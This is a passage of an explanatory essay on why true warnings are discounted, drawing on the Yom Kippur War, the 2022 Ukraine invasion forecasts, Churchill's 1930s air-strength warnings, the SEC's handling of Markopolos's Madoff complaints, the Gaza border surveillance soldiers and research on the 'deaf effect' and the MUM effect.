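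Fear of alarming the public may also have played a part, since The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* reports that Dayan worried about panic. But the commission held that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week even with the information he had, which suggests that the drawbacks of a call-up were tolerable.

American analysts made the same mistake, although their country had not paid for an alert that spring. In a May 1973 estimate, the CIA had even written that Sadat might start a war he expected to lose, "in spite of the military consequences", to force Washington to act. That month Roger Merrick, a fairly junior State Department analyst, wrote that without a credible American peace initiative, war within six months was more likely than not, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*. The American error suggests that fixed assumptions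 could have caused the surprise even without Blue-White. But it is not independent evidence, because Penney lists excessive reliance on Israel's judgement among the causes of the American error.

The commission recommended that Zeira, his head of research and Elazar lose their posts. It cleared Dayan, who had followed his advisers, and praised Meir for the mobilisation. It also objected that a single body had supplied every intelligence assessment the government saw. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* questions this complaint because one commissioner, Yigael Yadin, had been pressing for second opinions for a decade. Yadin's motive does not make the complaint wrong, and after May Zeira's superiors lacked a second opinion more than anything else.

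### The dates that passed in 2022

Russia, too, had caused a scare before it attacked. In April 2021 it massed troops near Ukraine, as many as 80,000 by Ukrainian estimates, but did not invade. By October, American officials had detailed intelligence on a Russian plan for something much larger. BBC's *Ukraine* recounts that in early November President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to say that Washington knew about the plan.

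Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, trace the warnings that preceded Russia's 2022 invasion. British officials grew worried when Russian units and large stocks of ammunition stayed in Belarus after an exercise. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. Predictions of the exact date were less reliable. Officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, eight days after the second date, whereas Stalin's sources in 1941 had often been wrong by weeks or months.

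Some people noticed the errors. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in May 2023 that the British and Americans had been "a little more courageous" and had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. But the doubts began before most of the mistakes. In late January, when only the first predicted date had passed, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, already regarded the build-up as psychological pressure. Kahl said at about the same time that Moscow had not yet decided to attack, which was also the prevailing American view. German and American assessments did not clearly diverge until February, when Biden declared himself "convinced" and Kahl reportedly told Burns that there would be no invasion. Kahl was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and *Der Spiegel* reported that special forces had to get him out.

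### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted

The oldest false alarm that people remembered in 2022 was Iraq. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found the stockpiles after the invasion. France and Germany had opposed that war, so they gained credibility from the outcome, somewhat as Zeira had after doubting an earlier alarm. Gustafson and colleagues write that Iraq tarnished the reputations of American and British intelligence.

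Earlier false alarms probably had some effect on Paris and Berlin in 2022, but they explain less than one might expect. Anyone could see the Russian troops in commercial satellite pictures, and French military intelligence later said it had followed the build-up closely. The French disagreed about what Vladimir Putin would do with the troops. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, said his services thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected any attack to wait for better weather. They were not persuaded until allies sent them intelligence on the evening before the invasion.

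They assumed that Putin, like them, expected an invasion to bring Russia heavy losses. They were right about the losses, which American officials privately put at 300,000 casualties by August 2023, but Putin did not foresee them. Stalin had made a similar mistake when he trusted Hitler to avoid a war on two fronts. The Americans wrongly thought that Kyiv could easily fall, which may have helped them predict the invasion, because it looked more plausible to analysts who shared some of Putin's low opinion of Ukraine's army.

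The warnings themselves did damage in Ukraine. In January 2022 Zelensky asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because invasion scares were causing panic in the markets, and estimates of the economic cost exceeded $15 billion. He later said that sowing chaos before an invasion would have made people flee and left the country easier to conquer. He therefore had reason to hide any fears, so his public calm is weak evidence of what he believed. Accounts of what he said and thought in private are better evidence. He reportedly told Biden that the Russians were not going to invade, and an adviser close to him said he had believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Because a panic would have done so much harm, he had a strong incentive to believe that.

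His doubts had military consequences. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, but political barriers held him back. Ukrainian officers expected fighting mainly in the eastern Donbas region, where it had gone on since 2014, and thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Russia therefore outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one at the start.

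In March 2022 the press reported that General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, had lost his post, with sources citing "insufficient" briefing on the threat to Ukraine. Kahl still had his post more than a year later. If Putin had sent his troops home that spring, Vidaud's estimate would probably have earned him the kind of reputation that Zeira had in the summer of 1973 for the same estimate.

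### Publishing the intelligence

Washington responded to the doubts by showing more of its evidence. Biden told his officials to share intelligence with allies so that they would see an invasion as at least plausible, and then to declassify some of it for the public. In January 2022 the American and British governments accused Russia of preparing a replacement government for Kyiv. Shortly before the invasion, Britain's defence ministry tweeted the likely routes of attack, which proved correct. Commercial satellite images also helped, because people who distrusted the CIA after Iraq could see the tanks for themselves, although the images could not show what Putin intended.

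The campaign seems to have worked best on governments that were already inclined to act. In London, the intelligence strengthened the case for sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles. Burns said that allied leaders credited American intelligence with helping hold the alliance together, though as CIA director he was not a neutral witness. The campaign failed to persuade Zelensky or Kahl, and it did not persuade the French until the last evening.

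According to NDU Press (2023), the disclosures did not change Putin's plans to invade, but may have stopped Russia from staging attacks to use as a pretext. Such a success is hard to prove, as it was with the Y2K repairs.

Gustafson and colleagues think the strategy succeeded because the forecasts came true, which means the invasion did more than the disclosures to restore the agencies' reputations. They worry about Washington's later release of intelligence in which its analysts had only low or medium confidence. One official explained that the intelligence "doesn't have to be solid" as long as it came out before Putin acted.

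## Why did Churchill's record count against the rearmament warnings?

From 1933, Winston Churchill warned the House of Commons that Germany was secretly building an air force that would overtake Britain's. He was a Conservative MP with no government post, and many colleagues distrusted his judgement because of mistakes he had made on other subjects. Their distrust probably reduced his influence somewhat. But ministers already knew much of what he told them, had good grounds to dispute some of his figures, and had other reasons for rearming slowly.

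The familiar story that Churchill gave accurate warnings and nobody believed him comes largely from Churchill himself. In *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, Peden traces it to the first volume of Churchill's history of the Second World War, published in 1948.

### The charges against Churchill

The most damaging charge concerned the Dardanelles, the straits that lead towards Istanbul. In 1915 Churchill, then navy minister, pressed for an attack there that failed, with heavy losses at Gallipoli. According to Churchill Archives Centre's *Churchill’s reputation in the 1930s*, people blamed him mainly for proposing a risky attack without thinking it through. The historian Robin Prior has argued that other leaders were at least as much at fault, but the affair dogged Churchill for decades, as London Review of Books' *mule races and pillow fights* notes.

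As Chancellor of the Exchequer, Churchill returned Britain to the gold standard in 1925, at an exchange rate that critics thought too high. During the General Strike of 1926 he antagonised the trade unions. *New Book Makes Same Old Arguments* (Brendon, 2021) summarises *Churchill: A Study in Failure* (1970), in which the historian Robert Rhodes James counted both among Churchill's errors. Churchill had also left the Conservatives for the Liberals and later come back, which looked like opportunism.

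Between 1931 and 1935, Churchill fought his own party's plans for limited self-government in India. He mocked Gandhi as a "seditious Middle Temple lawyer" posing as a holy man when most politicians were coming to accept some Indian self-rule. The Churchill Archives Centre suggests that people who heard him insist on Britain's destiny to rule India assumed he was equally out of touch when he called for more weapons. *A One-Man Party* (1931), in New Zealand's *The Dominion*, quoted an observer who wrote of the "millions who distrust and cordially detest him".

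In December 1936 Churchill supported King Edward VIII, who wanted to marry a divorced American, and asked for more time when Parliament wanted the matter settled. This lowered his standing again, but it can't explain why MPs doubted him in 1934.

### The air-strength figures

Churchill made his most detailed claims on 28 November 1934. Hansard's *HC Deb 28 November 1934 vol 295 cc857-983* (1934), the official record of the debate, shows that he sent his main points in advance to Stanley Baldwin, the minister who would reply, and invited Baldwin to correct him. ibiblio's *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter from an official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF), later compared the British estimates with surviving German records.

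| Date | Churchill on the German air force | Baldwin's reply | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1934 | "Rapidly approaching equality" with Britain's | 600 to 1,000 military aircraft, under half of British strength in Europe | 584 operational aircraft in December |
| November 1935 | At least as strong as Britain's | Britain still nearly 50% ahead in Europe | No German count known to the RAF's historians |
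| End of 1936 | Nearly 50% stronger | No figure | No German count known to them |
| 1937 | Nearly double | "Considerably exaggerated" | No German count known to them |

Baldwin was right about the situation at the time, and his lower estimate was almost exact. The forecasts are harder to judge, because both men assumed that Germany would not speed up its programme, but it did in January 1935. By September 1939 Germany had 3,609 first-line aircraft (those in regular squadrons, not in reserve), while Britain had 1,476 at home. Churchill was right that Germany would pull far ahead, though these figures do not show whether it did so by the dates he gave.

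Much of the argument depended on which aircraft people counted. In early 1935 the RAF had roughly 900 first-line aircraft, but at least 3,000 operational aircraft including reserves. Germany had fewer than 1,000 operational aircraft in total. Britain therefore led by three to one in operational aircraft, but seemed nearly equal to Germany when people compared the German total with Britain's first line alone.

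Historians have repeated some of the exaggeration. Martin Gilbert, Churchill's official biographer, wrote in 1976 that Churchill's long-term predictions had been right and that Germany had at least 4,300 first-line aircraft by September 1939. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, corrected this to 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft, so Gilbert's figure was almost 50% too high. The RAF history's larger count of 3,609 presumably includes aircraft under repair.

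Churchill was more careful than some of his allies. He said Germany had 200 to 300 fast civil aircraft that it could quickly turn into bombers, close to the Air Ministry's estimate of about 250. Another MP, Captain Guest, claimed 1,800, and Lord Rothermere's newspapers claimed about 2,400, according to Purves (1967), in *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939*. Purves concludes that the government's figures were usually closer to the truth than those of the press or private MPs. Listeners who grouped Churchill with the people making wilder claims would have had some reason to doubt him, but his estimate on this point deserved more trust than theirs.

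Churchill's worst overstatement was about bombing. He told the Commons that a week or ten days of intensive attack on London would kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people. In 1940 and 1941, German bombers took about eight months to kill roughly 40,000 civilians in all of Britain.

### Officials who supplied the figures

Churchill got much of his information from inside the government. Six days before the November debate, Desmond Morton, an intelligence official who studied German industry, sent him an estimate of 1,000 German military aircraft and over 3,000 pilots, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre. Ralph Wigram, who headed the Foreign Office department that dealt with Germany, also passed him information. Wigram's superior, Sir Robert Vansittart, whose private informants included someone in the German Air Ministry, admitted telling Churchill whatever he knew.

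These officials were on one side of a dispute within the government. Purves finds that in early 1934 the Foreign Office and the Air Ministry began to disagree about German air strength, partly because they relied on different sources. Churchill was therefore hearing from people who thought the official estimates were too low. Morton's figure for the number of aircraft Germany already had was about 70% too high.

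Churchill also drew conclusions from public facts. In March 1935, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Churchill warns of German rearmament*, he pointed out that the population of Dessau, home of the Junkers aircraft works, had grown by 13,000 in a year. Anyone could check that figure, but it gave only a rough idea of how many aircraft the works produced.

Churchill could not name the civil servants who were passing him secrets. Baldwin took advantage of this in the November debate, remarking that Churchill probably had many sources and that none could guarantee the information. MPs who might have believed Vansittart had to take the same facts on Churchill's word, so Churchill's reputation mattered more than if his informants had been free to speak.

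### How far the government listened

In his reply, Baldwin did not mention Gallipoli or India. He disputed Churchill's figures, but accepted that Germany was creating an air force and that there were grounds for "very grave anxiety". A press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, described a widespread view after the debate that Britain now had no alternative to building aircraft on a large scale. Many listeners evidently accepted that the danger was growing without accepting Churchill's timetable.

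Ministers became more alarmed in March 1935, when Hitler told two visiting British ministers that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. The Air Staff, the RAF's senior commanders, correctly replied that Britain was still considerably stronger, but the Cabinet believed Hitler.

On 22 May Baldwin told the Commons that his November estimate of Germany's future strength had been "completely wrong". Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935) also records him saying that his only facts were those Hitler had given. He announced a new target of about 1,500 first-line aircraft by March 1937, two years earlier than the Air Staff had proposed.

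The admission seemed to prove Churchill right, and Baldwin did concede that Germany had increased production faster than his advisers expected. But the ibiblio history calls it "inaccurate and unnecessary", because Baldwin's forecast had assumed no German acceleration and Hitler's claim of parity was false. Hitler had every reason to frighten the British, yet his claim had done more to change ministers' minds than Churchill's speeches. The Press' *German Aerial Expansion* (1936) reported that Baldwin gave a more guarded account in July 1936, denying that he had disregarded his advisers' warnings in 1934.

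Churchill also gained some official access. According to the International Churchill Society, the new air minister asked in July 1935 whether Churchill could join a government sub-committee on air defence research, and Baldwin, by then prime minister, readily agreed. Baldwin may have hoped to soften a critic, but he is unlikely to have admitted Churchill to secret discussions if he thought him merely a crank.

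Historians disagree about how much Churchill's record harmed his campaign. Rhodes James asked why Churchill had persuaded so few people at the time if war had been as easy to prevent as he later claimed. Peden summarises the answer by saying that Churchill's stances on India and the abdication hurt him among Conservatives, and that he had a reputation for enjoying war. He also lost potential Labour and Liberal allies because he did not share their belief that the League of Nations should stop Japan and Italy, and because he stayed neutral over the Spanish Civil War. These potential allies disagreed with his policy, which is different from doubting his facts.

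In the official biography, Gilbert restated Churchill's own case at length, largely from Churchill's papers. Rhodes James called the biography a "case for the defence", though he had a grievance because Churchill's son Randolph had dismissed him from its research team, as Langworth recalls in *A Good House of Commons Man*. Stewart argues in *Winston Churchill and the Conservative Party, 1929-37* that Churchill's campaign over India did less harm to his rearmament campaign than other historians have claimed. In Stewart's view, Churchill already had little prospect of a bigger role in his party in 1929, before most of the quarrels that supposedly ruined him.

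### Other reasons for going slowly

Many voters wanted fewer weapons. At the time of the November 1934 debate, campaigners were collecting answers to the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national poll that asked whether people favoured abolishing military aircraft by international agreement. The Labour speaker who followed Baldwin said the replies so far were overwhelmingly in favour. In November 1936 Baldwin told the Commons that nothing he could think of would have made losing an election more certain than calling for rearmament a few years earlier. He cited the pacifist feeling shown at a by-election in Fulham (quoted in Lewis, *Britain and the coming of war*). Baldwin was defending his own conduct, so his speech is weaker evidence than the replies to the ballot.

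Fear of bombing added to the demand for disarmament. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through*, Baldwin used the title phrase in 1932 to argue for limits on air weapons. People who believed no defence was possible could agree with Churchill that an air attack would be horrific and still reject rearmament. His casualty estimates may even have strengthened their case.

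The Treasury worried about the cost of rearmament, and the Cabinet did not want to disrupt ordinary industry. Even so, defence spending rose from 2.5% of national output in 1935 to 3.8% in 1937, according to Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026). Later in 1937, ministers rejected an Air Staff plan because of its cost.

The Air Staff had a technical reason for caution, which was that aircraft were becoming obsolete quickly. Britain's fastest fighter in 1934 flew at 223 miles an hour, and the Spitfire of 1939 at 355. France had ordered aircraft in a hurry between 1933 and 1935, and by 1938 its air force was full of machines unfit to fight the Germans. The historian John Charmley argues that if the government had followed Churchill's advice, Britain would have had more aircraft that were useless by 1940. This is a serious objection to faster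 production in 1934, but a weaker one to spending more on factories and training, which would still have been useful when the new designs arrived.

Distrust of Churchill was probably not the main obstacle to rearmament, which sped up after Germany took over Austria in March 1938 rather than after his reputation improved. The abdication had damaged him again little more than a year earlier. Within days of the takeover, the Cabinet approved the Air Staff's fuller plan and dropped the rule against interfering with normal trade. Monthly aircraft production rose from 158 in April 1938 to nearly 800 by the outbreak of war.

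### Which mistakes were relevant?

A mistake on another subject is evidence against a warning if the fault behind the mistake could also have produced the warning. Suppose an MP thinks Churchill is equally likely to be careful or reckless with facts, and that careful speakers exaggerate figures like those in his rearmament warnings 20% of the time and reckless ones 60%. The MP would initially put the chance that Churchill's figures are exaggerated at 40%.

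If reckless people are three times as likely as careful ones to have made a particular past mistake, learning of it raises that chance to 50%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely to have made it, the chance rises to about 42%. (The numbers are invented.)

Five such weak pieces of evidence would raise the chance to about 49%, so a long list of loosely relevant blunders can matter. But the calculation treats each blunder as separate evidence. If the same stubbornness led Churchill to fight for British rule in India and for Edward VIII, the MP should not count it twice. A list compiled by critics also leaves out the successes. Brendon makes this complaint about Geoffrey Wheatcroft's 2021 biography, which likens Churchill to a stopped clock that was right only in 1940. Churchill had, for instance, made sure the fleet was ready for war in 1914.

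Because Gallipoli involved military judgement, it gave listeners reason to ask whether Churchill had thought through his plans for expanding the RAF, though it was little evidence of whether he could count German aircraft accurately. His decision to return Britain to the gold standard gave them reason to check his economics, including his claim that £50 million or £100 million would be a cheap price for security.

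The dispute over India was mostly about whether Britain ought to rule the country, and a person can be wrong about that and right about aircraft. Experiments on political disagreement and expertise have found that people often fail to separate such questions. But Churchill's India campaign also offered some evidence about his motives. Stewart argues that he hoped to divide the Conservatives so badly that they would have to bring him and his allies into the Cabinet. An MP who suspected that the air warnings were another bid for office had good reason to want the figures checked. Ministers could compare his figures with their own intelligence, so they had less excuse than ordinary MPs for relying on his reputation.

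Churchill's critics could have made more use of the most relevant part of his record. In the 1920s he played a major part in the rule that told the armed forces to plan on no major war for ten years, according to Battle of Britain Beacon's *A History of the Battle of Britain*. The forecast was sound while he was at the Treasury, which he left in June 1929, more than ten years before war came in September 1939. But the rule left aircraft firms short of money, and rebuilding them took years that Britain did not have. Critics could therefore fairly doubt his judgement on defence spending, but they had much less reason to treat him as a habitual alarmist, because he had argued for low spending when Germany was weak and changed his mind after Hitler came to power.

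## Does a low-status messenger make a true warning count for less?

Low status probably does make a true warning count for less, but not by as much as the famous cases suggest. In experiments, people act less readily on bad news from someone they find less credible, and people who feel powerful take less advice, whoever gives it. But the American regulators who failed to act on Harry Markopolos's warnings about Bernard Madoff also mishandled a complaint from a respected hedge fund manager. The Israeli army, which discounted reports from young conscripts on the Gaza border, had also dismissed Hamas's own attack plan.

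### Rank, credentials and manner

MPs could judge Churchill by decades of public decisions, but most warners have no such record, so listeners judge them by rank, credentials and manner. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) cites many studies in which people gave more weight to advisers who were experienced, knowledgeable or confident.

These shortcuts make sense when they go with accuracy and the listener can't easily check the claim. Experience usually goes with accuracy. Confidence is a poorer guide, because *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) points out that its correlation with accuracy is positive but often weak.

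Suppose a fraud office finds that 40% of tips from company insiders are true, but only 5% of tips from outsiders (the numbers are invented). It should read the insiders' tips first. Suppose it then runs a check that 90% of true tips and 10% of false tips pass. A tip that passes has an 86% chance of being true if it came from an insider, and 32% if it came from an outsider. After a second, independent and equally accurate check, the figures are 98% and 81%. Status should therefore affect which warnings the office examines first, but matter less as evidence comes in. If the office refuses to check outsiders' tips at all, it will never get that evidence. Even a 5% chance of an enormous fraud justifies a few telephone calls under the cost-loss rule.

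### Deaf to bad news

The deaf effect is a decision-maker's failure to heed reported bad news. Keil and Robey coined the term in 2001 after studying auditors of computer projects, who described organisations that would not act on their reports.

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, had participants play a decision-maker on a failing project and varied the credibility of the auditor who reported the bad news. Participants thought the message was more relevant when it came from a credible auditor, and those who thought it relevant were more willing to change course. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the message seemed.

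*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a follow-up experiment with 105 undergraduates. Each played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to choose between launching the system and holding it back for more testing. Besides the messenger's credibility, the experiment varied whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job. Both factors affected how relevant the message seemed, and so did the student's own view of the risk.

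In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014), Lee, Cuellar and colleagues found that men perceived less risk than women and were more willing to take risks, so they were more likely to ignore bad news. Cuellar's *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) reports that people also ignore bad news more often when they think the setting is highly political.

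Credibility differs from status, though. A student who discounts an auditor with doubtful credentials may be making sensible use of the information provided. These experiments show that doubts about a messenger can change a listener's decision, but not how often real managers doubt people they should believe.

*Who Gets Credit for Input?* (Howell, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) examined which of 693 employees in 89 units of American credit unions got credit from their supervisors for speaking up. According to a Bloomberg summary quoted in NYU Stern's *Research Scholar Taeya Howell's research on managerial recognition of employee input* (2015), bosses were less likely to value or even notice suggestions from people who were quiet, new to the job or from racial minorities. Being new might be a fair reason for some doubt, since a newcomer knows less about the branch, but race has no bearing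 on whether a suggestion is good. However, the study concerned everyday suggestions, and a boss who overlooks an employee's suggestion might still respond if the same person reported a fire.

### Powerful listeners

Warnings in an organisation usually travel upwards, so the listener tends to have more power than the warner. See and colleagues studied how power affects listeners by measuring how far people moved from their own first estimate towards an adviser's. Someone who guesses $40,000, hears $50,000 and settles on $42,000 has moved 20% of the way.

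In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and some about their recent meals. All of them saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar. The group that wrote about having power moved only 19% of the way towards the right answer, compared with 28% for the group that wrote about lacking it and 26% for the group that wrote about meals. The first group was also more confident in its initial guesses, which were no more accurate than the other groups'.

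Another experiment used real advice of mixed quality. When 126 students estimated university tuition fees, the high-power group moved 19% of the way toward the advice and the low-power group 25%. The high-power group's final answers were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The low-power group would have cut their average error to $8,250 if they had always averaged their own estimates with the adviser's. Nearly everybody gives advice too little weight, and feeling powerful apparently makes them give it even less.

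Writing about power for a few minutes is a weak substitute for having it at work, but See and colleagues found a similar pattern in real jobs. In their study of 208 people about to start a business degree, co-workers gave slightly lower ratings for taking advice to those who reported more power in their jobs. Co-workers also tended to rate people who took more advice as better leaders.

Findings by Tost and colleagues suggest that people who feel powerful may ignore even expert warners. In one experiment, 199 students estimated people's weights from photographs, with help from an adviser who was either in the top 5% of earlier participants or average. Students who had written about lacking power ignored the average adviser 31% of the time and the expert only 7% of the time. Those who had written about having power ignored both more than half the time. They felt more competitive after getting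 expert advice, which suggests they saw the expert as a rival. In a further experiment, powerful participants gave expert advice more weight when they were encouraged to feel cooperative.

If that is right, better credentials would do little to help a warner persuade a powerful listener. But there is reason to be cautious about the data. After allegations that Francesca Gino had falsified data in other papers, which she denies, some of her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in their joint papers came from. It lists all four experiments in this paper as Gino's. The listing is not evidence that anything is wrong with them, but their effects are strikingly large. In the paper's coin-jar experiment, low-power students moved 63% of the way towards the advice and high-power students 14%. The gap was 49 percentage points, compared with nine in See and colleagues'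 very similar task, which is probably the safer guide.

### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

Bernard Madoff, a well-known Wall Street figure, ran a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones, until he confessed in December 2008. Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst with no connection to Madoff's firm, had sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) three versions of a complaint, in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. In the last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 red flags, such as impossibly steady returns, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

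The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why nobody had acted on this and summarised the findings for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). The 2005 complaint went to the New York office, where Simona Suh, a lawyer who had never handled a Ponzi case, did much of the work. In sworn testimony to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009), Suh said her only concern about Markopolos was that he had no personal knowledge of the fraud. She thought most of his points amounted to saying that the returns were too good to be true.

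Suh's branch chief, Meaghan Cheung, wrote that she had "some qualms" about a self-described independent fraud analyst. The Boston office, which knew Markopolos, reported that he had very good sources but could be credulous. It also said that some of his tips had led to good cases while others came to nothing. Suh thought this record counted in his favour, and said his interest in a reward made no difference to her.

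Markopolos's lack of standing didn't stop the office from opening a case, because Cheung's superior thought an alleged fraud of that size had to be investigated. But it may have affected how the staff treated him afterwards. He offered to travel to New York, but apparently nobody accepted. When Suh asked about contacting the people named in Markopolos's report, Cheung said no. Markopolos (2009) wrote in *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* that he doubted Cheung knew enough about derivatives to follow the argument.

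Other complaints allow a rough test of how much his status mattered.

| SEC received | Source | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 and March 2001 | Markopolos | Apparently nothing |
| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager | An examination that looked for a different offence |
| April 2004 | An investment firm's internal e-mails | Another examination with the same focus |
| October 2005 | Markopolos | An investigation that ended with Madoff registering as an investment adviser |

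The hedge fund manager's warning led to an examination, whereas Markopolos's early complaints seem to have led to nothing. The manager's standing may have helped get the examination, but it didn't help the examiners find the fraud. Both examinations started late, had inexperienced teams, and concentrated on front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from them. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one of them about the other.

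SEC staff then treated those examinations as a reason to doubt Markopolos. Peter Lamore, an examiner who joined the 2005 investigation, told Suh and Cheung that the recent examination could refute most of the allegations. But that examination had tested for front-running, which Markopolos had listed as the "unlikely" explanation. By offering two theories, he had given the SEC one that was easy to dismiss. Suh soon learned that the examiners had focused on front-running, but she still thought a Ponzi scheme was less likely because several teams had been inside the firm, even though she knew that much of what they had learned came from Madoff.

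Madoff's status probably mattered more than Markopolos's. Suh testified that Madoff "didn't fit the profile of a Ponzi schemer", though she had no fear of offending anyone important. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung* denies that Madoff's reputation affected the case at all, and Kotz found no sign that senior officials had interfered. But a good reputation can make an accusation seem improbable without intimidating anyone.

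Some of the doubts about the complaint were reasonable, because it argued from inference, without documents or a witness from inside the firm. But several private firms with no power to demand records saw the same red flags and decided not to invest. Suh confirmed one of the complaint's claims, that Madoff held only cash at the end of the year, and wrote a note beside it that she thinks was "Seems true".

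The staff also had reasons to finish quickly. Cheung's lawyers describe a branch with few attorneys, a heavy caseload and a separate project on unpaid debts. Suh said that towards the end, her superiors' goal was to have Madoff register as an adviser "and then we're done".

SEC staff also failed to act on information from sources whose standing nobody questioned, which is the best evidence against blaming Markopolos's low status for their inaction. During the 2005 investigation, they asked the industry's self-regulatory body whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. It reported that he held none, and they didn't follow up. In one of the earlier examinations, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing trades had reported no activity in the account, and staff didn't pursue that either. Kotz concluded that the 2005 inquiries would have exposed the fraud if the staff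 had pursued them. Higher status might have got Markopolos a meeting, but investigators who overlooked those replies could easily have overlooked his evidence too.

### The soldiers who watched the Gaza border

Israel's surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border were mostly women conscripts, many aged 19 or 20. They watched camera feeds and reported anything unusual. In the months before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, they reported fighters rehearsing raids, flying drones and studying the fence. Survivors and former members of the unit later told journalists that officers had dismissed these reports. Hamas killed or kidnapped many of the soldiers on duty at the Nahal Oz base.

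Some of the soldiers told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that officers would have listened to men watching the same screens. That is plausible but hard to test. The soldiers were also young and low-ranking, so the effect of their gender can't be separated from the effects of their age and rank. Sociologists have long treated gender as a mark of status in groups, but *The Most Influential Person in the Room*, a 2026 conference paper, cites recent evidence that people now see women and men as equally competent, so gender's current effect on influence is uncertain.

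The conscripts had one advantage because reporting was their job, and Cuellar's experiment suggests that this affects how a message comes across. But their job was to say what they saw, while intelligence officers decided what it meant. A conscript who went beyond reporting men near the fence and said that Hamas was preparing an invasion was doing the officers' job.

The content of the reports also made them easy to discount. Hamas had trained near the border for years without invading, so an officer could assume another exercise was routine, as Israeli analysts had assumed about Egypt's exercises in 1973. The soldiers' most valuable information was that the pattern had changed, which is easier to notice after months of watching the same screen than from a single report. Acting on it would also have meant keeping more troops on the border, but the army wanted those troops in the West Bank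 and expected its new barrier and sensors to protect the border.

Above all, commanders had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, according to the army's own inquiry, published in February 2025. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year beforehand, and that officials had judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

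The analyst had expertise that the conscripts lacked, but her warning still went unheeded. She was also a woman addressing a senior officer, so her status could still have affected the response. The captured plan is stronger evidence because nobody could have dismissed it over a young soldier's rank or sex. Officers who didn't believe Hamas's own plan would probably have explained away the same sightings from a male sergeant.

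Status may still have had an effect. A senior officer who noticed the changes at the fence could have demanded a meeting or taken the matter to another general. The conscripts depended on their superiors to pass their warnings on, and some said officers had threatened to punish them if they kept raising the matter.

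## What happens to people who carry bad news up a hierarchy?

People tend to dislike whoever brings them bad news, and some bosses punish the messenger. Colleagues who see this happen learn to keep quiet or soften what they report. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News* repeats Plutarch's story about Tigranes II of Armenia, who had a messenger beheaded for telling him that a Roman army was coming. After that, nobody dared to bring him news. Plutarch was writing more than 150 years later, so the story may be embellished. There is better evidence for the dislike and the silence, but evidence of punishment comes mostly from individual cases.

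### A message for Glen Lester

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited students for what they called a study of consumer preferences. While comparing deodorants, some students overheard that someone named Glen Lester should call home at once because there was very good news for him. Others heard that the news was very bad. A man then walked in and introduced himself as Glen Lester.

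Nine students with good news gave Glen the full message immediately, compared with two of those with bad news, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. Students with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was. If a student said nothing, Glen waited about a minute and remarked that he was anxious about the call. Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014) reports that all but one student had passed on the message by the end. Rosen and Tesser called people's greater reluctance to pass on bad news than good news the MUM effect, for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages. In their experiment, the effect made messages late and vague but rarely stopped them.

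Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had volunteers give people their test results. The volunteers were slower to deliver a bad result only when they thought the test-taker could see them, so they may have been worried about looking callous. But Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found more evidence of concern for the recipient. Students imagined that a close friend had asked about an exam result. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of being blamed. Both explanations could be right, since Bond and Anderson's volunteers were dealing with strangers.

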